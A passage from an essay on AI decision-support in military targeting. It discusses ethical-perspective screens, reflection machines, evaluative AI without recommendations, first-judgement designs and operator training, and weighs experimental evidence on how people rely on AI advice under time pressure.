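flying high: 5 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 2 = 12

flying low: 5 × 2 + 3 × (−2) + 1 = 5

The drone flies high. Troop safety has the largest weight but makes no difference here, because both altitudes score 2 for it. If someone gave flying low a 4 for troop safety because the cameras would see more, its total would be 15 and the drone would fly low over the village. The bars don't show how the scores were chosen. Steen and colleagues also point out that the soldiers' safety and the population's trust have no common measure, and that the result depends on which outcomes designers count. An operator could also pick the time span that supports what they already want to do.

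In the duty-based version, a pop-up names a relevant duty, such as protecting civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, and suggests consulting a commander. Naming a duty does not help when duties conflict, as when soldiers must both fight the enemy and spare civilians. The officer at the apartment building presumably knows both duties already. The suggestion to consult a commander may be more useful, because none of the three capabilities provides a second opinion.

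The relational version shows whom a decision would affect. For a hospital, the tablet shows the manager's name and photograph and notes that the building also distributes food and water. This mostly gives the operator better, timely information that a list of targets would leave out. But somebody has to choose which people to show, and the information may be wrong, since fighters sometimes pose as civilians. The photograph can also sway the operator, as can any interface that conveys emotion.

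The virtue-based version reminds the operator of qualities the situation may call for, such as compassion, and of someone who showed them, such as a "Lieutenant Jones" on a mission in 2018. Ideally, the operator already knows the case from training. The reminder contains no new facts about the people on the screen, and the lieutenant's situation may have differed in the way that matters most. Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, also wants to adapt moral role models to military use, along with mandatory override mechanisms and training for specific contexts.

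Steen and colleagues describe their four versions as thought experiments and say that nobody should build the screens as drawn. They report no trial with operators, so we don't know whether any of the screens would improve a decision. They suggest combining the four, since each might make up for what another leaves out. For the apartment building, a combined screen might show the expected deaths, the duty to take care, a ground-floor bakery that feeds the street's residents, and an earlier case in which an officer waited. If these considerations conflict, the officer still has to decide which matters most.

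### Questions instead of answers

Steen and colleagues borrow the term "moral crutches" from Haselager and Mecacci to describe AI tools that support people's moral agency, as opposed to attempts to build ethics into the machine. The metaphor also suggests a danger, since relying on these tools for too long may weaken people's own moral judgement, as leaning on a crutch can weaken a leg.

A reflection machine is a tool of this kind. Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose it as a second program that runs beside a decision-support system and questions the decision that the user is about to make. The questions draw on three kinds of evidence. If the officer were about to approve artillery, they might be:

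- *The weakest evidence for the decision.* You are relying on the lack of phone signals. Would people in hiding leave their phones on?
- *The strongest evidence for an alternative.* There is washing on a balcony. Could somebody be at home?
- *Missing evidence that could change the decision.* The sensors cannot reach the cellar. Can anyone find out who is there?

Haselager and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 40-year-old man who has chronic back pain. A support tool puts his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy. His pain persists, and a physiotherapist there thinks of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after an operation his symptoms are gone. A reflection machine might have prompted the surgeon to consider stenosis at the start.

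A reflection machine adds to the three capabilities by asking for the operator's own reasons rather than explaining the system's. It might also ask about values, for example whether the officer would accept the same risk if the soldiers' families lived in the building. But the questions can also mislead, and a clever objection may lead an operator to abandon a good decision. Haselager and colleagues warn that the people who design the questions become part of the chain of responsibility, and that an overly complex reflection machine would be another black box.

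Their medical version was still hypothetical in 2023. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) have since sorted possible questions into types, starting from the Socratic method that teachers use to expose assumptions. They discussed the list with two medical and three educational researchers but left testing which questions help to future work. They cite one encouraging experiment, in which people judged the logic of a claim better when it was phrased as a question. For example, "The patient has the flu because of a headache" became "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" Spotting a bad inference is useful in the apartment building case, but a moral decision involves more than that.

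### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposes removing the recommendation altogether. He compares today's support systems to a friend called Bluster, who tells you what to do and then defends the advice. He prefers Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. In his approach, called evaluative AI, the system may filter out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the remaining ones to examine and requests the evidence on both sides.

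Miller gives the example of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, of which the system highlights three. When the doctor selects one, the system shows that the lesion's colour and its place on the back support that diagnosis, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it. Miller bases the approach partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it.

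For the officer, the most important change would be losing the ranking. The system had ranked artillery first only because of the weight its designers had given a civilian death. Without a ranking, it could still report the expected deaths for each option, but the officer would have to weigh the options. That would take a moral choice away from the designers, which a better explanation alone would not do. Miller concedes that evaluative AI does not help people work out what they value, so the officer would get no help with the weighing.

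Several researchers have tested the idea on members of the public. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) asked people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked them to estimate whether someone earned more than the median income. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gave them 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. The table compares groups that saw only evidence with groups that received a recommendation.

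| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz | Benk and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, all groups | 302 | 375 | 290 |
| Quality of decisions without a recommendation | Better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time with a recommendation | 17.9 minutes for the whole task | 41 seconds per decision | 29 seconds per decision |
| Time without one | 18.1 minutes for the whole task | 52 seconds per decision | 49 seconds per decision |

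In the house-price experiment, people with a recommendation went along with 73.9% of the AI's wrong answers. Those who saw only evidence for each price gave the same wrong answer 53.3% of the time. However, the share of the AI's correct answers that people departed from rose from 17.8% to 24.4%. That was a good trade in the experiment because the AI was wrong about half of the houses. Suppose instead that it is wrong in ten cases out of 100. At the same rates, people would avoid about two of its errors (10 × 20.6%) and lose about six of its correct answers (90 × 6.6%). The two effects balance when the share of wrong answers is

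6.6 ÷ (20.6 + 6.6) = 24%.

If the machine were more reliable, removing its recommendation would take away more good advice than bad. Removing it could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice. People would probably treat a more reliable machine differently, so 24% is only a rough guide.

Evidence can mislead as much as a recommendation. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price. Similarly, an officer whose sensors all suggest that a building is empty could wrongly conclude that it is, even without a recommendation.

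Kornowicz's results are less favourable. The 91 participants who were offered evidence had to click to see it, and only 57 opened all of it every time. The group's estimates were the least accurate on average, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. When explaining their decisions, they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics of the person they were assessing, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. So the AI seems to have replaced some of their own thinking even though it recommended nothing. The test may be unfair to Miller, who meant his approach for people who know the field and are making infrequent decisions with more at stake.

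Benk and Miller found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before they said that a theme was present, while evidence alone had no significant effect. Accuracy figures don't show this change. In an invented example, two reviewers each check 100 possible targets, half of them genuine. One wrongly confirms ten and wrongly rejects ten, while the other wrongly confirms 15 and wrongly rejects five. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second approves five more strikes on people who are not combatants. People who knew more about the task were better at telling correct themes from incorrect ones, but recommendations lowered their standard of evidence just as much.

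Professionals may find the approach more useful than these participants did, but the evidence is thin. Fischer and colleagues describe a study in which physicians valued seeing both sides and felt more confident in their final decisions, although their diagnoses hardly improved. This added confidence could be harmful if it makes people less willing to reconsider. None of the three experiments in the table involved a moral decision. Each question had a right answer, so the results are relevant to whether the officer correctly judges that the building is empty, but hardly relevant to how much risk the officer should accept.

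### A first judgement before the machine's

Another way to protect people's own thinking is to have them answer before they see the AI's answer. Le and colleagues summarise earlier research on such designs. In one, people made a decision, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. In others, they had to request the AI's answer or wait 30 seconds for it. With these designs, people relied less on wrong recommendations, but they took longer and trusted the designs less. People who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, and found the AI more practical.

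Experts may react differently. In studies with radiologists, those who made a first judgement were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. An officer who has committed to a view may likewise defend it against a correct warning. A first judgement also doesn't always protect people from bad advice. In the experiment with drone alerts, most people gave up a correct first judgement after reading explanations of the AI's wrong one.

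A first judgement mainly helps the operator inspect the plan more independently, by giving them something to compare it with, though it gives them no new facts or powers. An officer who has already thought of finding a neighbour will notice that the system never considered it.

Before seeing the sensor data, an officer could write down how much danger the soldiers should accept to spare a family, which the data can't determine. That would make more sense than guessing whether the building is empty, since the officer is likely to guess badly and may then cling to the guess. If the officer later approves a plan that contradicts that written judgement, the system could point out the conflict. The officer might still have good reasons to depart from the earlier judgement, as people's stated priorities matched their decisions poorly in the triage experiments.

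### Training judgement and spending it carefully

Because all these tools depend on the person who uses them, Wood and Rebera would start with that person. In their view, good judgement can't be reduced to rules, so officers have to acquire it through habit and experience. They would build on the character education and situational awareness training that armies already provide. Officers should also know a particular system well enough to recognise when it is near its limits, and be honest about their own limits.

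Because they regard judgement as a finite resource, training has a second benefit. A veteran may decide quickly and with little effort where a novice would be exhausted. The commander with 30 easy and three hard decisions needed 120 points and had only 100. If training reduced the cost of a hard decision from 20 points to 13 (another invented figure), the total would be

30 × 2 + 3 × 13 = 99,

and the commander would not have to delegate anything. Of course, hard decisions can also become easier because someone has stopped caring about them, so trainers would have to check that the decisions are still good.

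When training is not enough, Wood and Rebera want commanders to save their judgement for the decisions that need it most. They describe a commander who can handle an enemy's build-up so far but would be overwhelmed if a second front opened. She should first look for simpler software or subordinates with time to spare. If there are none, she might let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or launch interceptors against incoming missiles, and keep the other decisions for herself. The advice seems sensible, although the analysis of surveillance data can shape the decisions she keeps. It is also uncertain whether all decisions draw on the same limited capacity for judgement, since a commander worn out by supply problems might still think clearly about a family in a cellar.

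Wood and Rebera argue for such training but report no trial of it, and Kahn and colleagues could not show that training explained the West Point cadets' results. More direct support comes from medicine. Fischer and colleagues report that studies have found that deliberate reflection improves diagnoses and works better than checklists or feedback. In Benk and Miller's experiment, everyone became better at recognising the themes with practice, and the group that practised without recommendations improved most. Armies could therefore use evidence-only systems in training, even if operators later work with recommendations.

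These results again come from tasks that somebody can mark. A trainer can test whether an officer asks about the cellar, or changes the plan when a neighbour reports three families inside. It is much harder to test whether the officer gives those families the right weight, because trainers may disagree about what the right weight is.

### What survives the time pressure of combat

Time pressure makes people rely on their tools, and *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence for this. The operators who most need help to think independently may therefore be the least willing to accept it. Miller expects people to avoid the extra work even when this makes their decisions worse, and thinks a plain recommendation can be better when time is limited. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that decision makers may prefer simple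 recommendations.

The delays in the experiments were short, but they add up. Suppose an operator with recommendations can just keep up with 30 plans an hour. If evidence without recommendations slowed the work as much as it did in Kornowicz's experiment, the operator would manage 24. With the larger slowdown Benk and Miller measured, the operator would manage 18. Commanders would have to add staff or accept fewer strikes, or operators would start to skip the evidence.

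Most of these tools are useless when an operator has only seconds to decide. The officer who learned of children at a window had three seconds left, less time than it takes to read a reflection machine's question. A 30-second wait for the AI's answer would have used up all the time available. Steen and colleagues leave open whether soldiers could apply four ethical perspectives during an operation, and suggest trying them in briefings, debriefings and training.

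Training has the best chance of working under fire, because operators complete it before combat begins. But trained people can still make mistakes under stress, and the crew who made the mistakes on the USS Vincennes were trained professionals.

The officer at the apartment building may have several minutes, enough for one or two good questions if no other plans are waiting. Commanders who decide in advance have more time. A commander who writes a directive for the guns the evening before could spend an hour on each question a reflection machine might ask, such as why to allow a 5% risk to civilians and not 2%, what the guns should do if soldiers lie wounded in the street, and who will listen if a neighbour runs out shouting.
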